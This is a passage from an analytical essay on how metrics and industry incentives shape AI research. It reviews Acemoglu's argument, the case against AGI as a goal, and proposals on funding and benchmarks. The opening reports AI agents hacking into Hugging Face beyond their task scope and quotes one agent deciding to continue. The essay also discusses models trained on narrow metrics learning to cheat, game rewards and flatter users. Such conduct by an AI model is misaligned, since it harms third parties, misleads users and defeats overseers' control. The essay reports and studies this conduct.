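In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing tasks they had been given. In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames such incidents on how companies train their models, not on the models being too advanced. The argument has four steps:

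1. Reinforcement learning relentlessly raises the quantities that laboratories choose, such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores.
2. These quantities are imperfect, so training also produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery.
3. Laboratories retrain a whole general model for each new speciality, so what it learns for one task may distort how it performs on others.
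4. The result is "distorted intelligence", and people should not rely on these models until developers have fixed the problem.

Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

The experiments with reward models and user feedback strongly support the first two steps. Acemoglu only suspects the third, because the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, which is some evidence for it. But general models have also become much better at varied paid work, as measured by the Remote Labor Index, so any distortion from narrow training has not stopped them from becoming more capable. A more capable agent that cheats may, however, do more damage.

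The remedies may work less well than Acemoglu hopes. The number of merged pull requests is about as simple as a metric can be, yet it did not reflect the decline in human review at the company that doubled its output. Confining a model to legal work would limit how far bad behaviour could spread, but the model could still learn to misstate the law if training rewarded persuasive briefs.

Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should serve. The leaders of AI companies have gained enormous wealth and political influence, and their interests differ from those of American workers or people in poorer countries. This objection would hold even if every metric were perfect, because a company could measure and provide exactly what its customers want while doing nothing for everyone else. That is a conflict of interests, and it becomes goal displacement only if the company had set out to serve the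 others too.

### The case against AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use the term AGI in incompatible ways, while its popularity makes them seem to agree. They argue that such a vague aim encourages weak science, because nobody can say in advance what would count as failure, and developers can choose whichever definition suits a benchmark or a product. It also lets researchers put off deciding which abilities matter, and to whom. Because current efforts depend on vast computing power, a few companies end up making those decisions for everyone. They conclude that the field should name specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

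OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports, it signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2023 under which it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This looks like a clear case of goal displacement, but a contract needs a test that lawyers can apply, and the agreement alone does not show that OpenAI's researchers used profit to choose their projects.

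An obvious alternative is to define AGI better. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this may avoid some of the problems and don't rule out a better version of the goal working. But they think the word attracts hype however carefully people define it, and that a single unifying goal leaves too little room for other goals.

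One proposal is that, if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI. Democratic procedures would fill in the details, so the proposal is more about who should decide than about what to aim for.

Their weakest premise is that the pursuit of AGI crowds out other research. Most AI publications are not about generative AI, and most respondents to the AAAI survey did not put the direct pursuit of AGI first. The premise is more convincing when applied to money and computing power, which publication counts do not measure.

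*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that shared tools and benchmarks have given one kind of language model so much momentum that researchers explore fewer alternatives. It adds that these models are unreliable on long tasks because errors build up over long outputs. Recent progress on whole freelance projects weakens the case that this is a basic limit. But the success of one approach can't show what the neglected ones would have achieved with the same resources.

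### Customers, shared methods and the lack of an original goal

Defenders of industry can reply that paying users show what they want. A subscriber who renews every month has tried the product and still thinks it's worth the price, which is better evidence than a researcher's guess about what society needs.

But payments give more weight to people with more money. Suppose 100,000 firms would each pay $1,000 for better advertising software, and 20 million poor farmers could each afford $1 for advice about their crops. The software would bring in $100 million and the advice only $20 million, even if the advice did far more good. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialise in topics such as advertising, which is consistent with this. Customers may also pay for something that harms them, as the people who preferred flattering advice might. Sales are therefore good evidence of what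 customers want, but not of what benefits them or anyone else.

Industry has paid for methods that also serve science and medicine. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and companies have released much of the software that universities use for deep learning. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study that found papers from industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. If companies develop an image-recognition method and hospital researchers apply it to scans, patients benefit, even though a count of research topics would suggest that companies neglect health.

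This reply depends on companies continuing to share their work. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Outsiders can still use many of these models, but they can't easily rebuild them or find out why they fail. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traced papers at ten leading conferences from 1998 to 2022 and found that more of them had industry funding over time. It also found that these papers increasingly cited one another and made less use of unfunded papers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that competition in research itself may decline when a few companies control the most advanced models.

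The third reply is that AI research never had a single original goal. In the 1950s researchers tried to build programs that reasoned logically, and in the 1980s they tried to capture the knowledge of human experts. The field was not purely academic in the past either. Klinger and colleagues found that the 15 most active companies took part in almost 60% of the AI papers on the archive in the mid-2000s, when it still held very few such papers.

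Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept all this, since they also deny that the field agrees on a goal. But it undermines the broader accusation that AI research has abandoned its purpose. The shift from logic to language models shows only that research changed direction. Researchers may have moved because the new methods worked better, because companies paid more, or both.

Displacement is easier to establish where somebody stated a purpose in advance. For example, a public funder may pay a team to improve stroke diagnosis. If the team spends the grant raising its score on an image benchmark and never checks whether doctors make better diagnoses, it has replaced the funder's goal with a measure. Of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 32 named a social need, so researchers could check whether anyone has since used the methods in those papers to meet it.

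### Proposals to widen control

Several governments offer academics computing power, or plan to, but demand far exceeds what they provide. In the years before 2023, Canada's public platform could meet only about 20% of academic demand for the chips most used in AI. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, compared with $1.5 billion from American government agencies outside defence and a planned $1.2 billion from the European Commission. Doubling both public budgets would have increased the combined total by less than 1%.

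Ahmed and colleagues want universities to have enough capacity to audit companies' models and build alternatives in the public interest, but do not think they need to do any particular share of the research. Audits can be much cheaper than building a leading model. The researchers who exposed the flaw in American hospitals' software needed patients' records more than supercomputers.

More computing power may not make research more varied. If governments give most of it to the leading universities, whose topics were already among the narrowest, they may get more of the same research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend spreading computing resources more evenly across different goals and methods.

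Funders could also set aside money for neglected subjects. Governments have considerable influence because they are a key source of funding for universities, which produced about two-thirds of the 2024 AI publications that Stanford HAI could trace to a sector. Klinger and colleagues see grounds for such a policy but warn of obstacles, including a lack of information. To follow it in the 1980s, a funder would have had to support neural networks while industry was investing heavily in expert systems. Funders could avoid having to pick the winner by giving small grants to several unfashionable methods, although most of the projects would probably fail.

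Another proposal is to let more people choose the measures. Haupt and colleagues have shown how workers' preferences could determine the weight of each question in a benchmark. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, people who had helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that wider participation would change what a laboratory builds. A company could also change its legal structure, though Lévesque finds that companies with very different structures all end up following the market.

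Evidence from AI conferences suggests that formal rules may have little effect by themselves. From 2019, the leading conferences introduced checklists or guidelines asking authors to document their experiments. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of documentation at five conferences. Only 15 of the 35 resulting trends improved faster after the change than before, which is no better than chance. Some had little room to improve because most papers already used open datasets. Hardware descriptions were the exception and improved faster at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS.

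The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, an increase that began years before the first checklist. Researchers changed their habits as sharing became normal in their field. Similarly, a panel of patients or workers could write an excellent benchmark, but laboratories would have little reason to care about it until reviewers, funders or customers asked for the scores.
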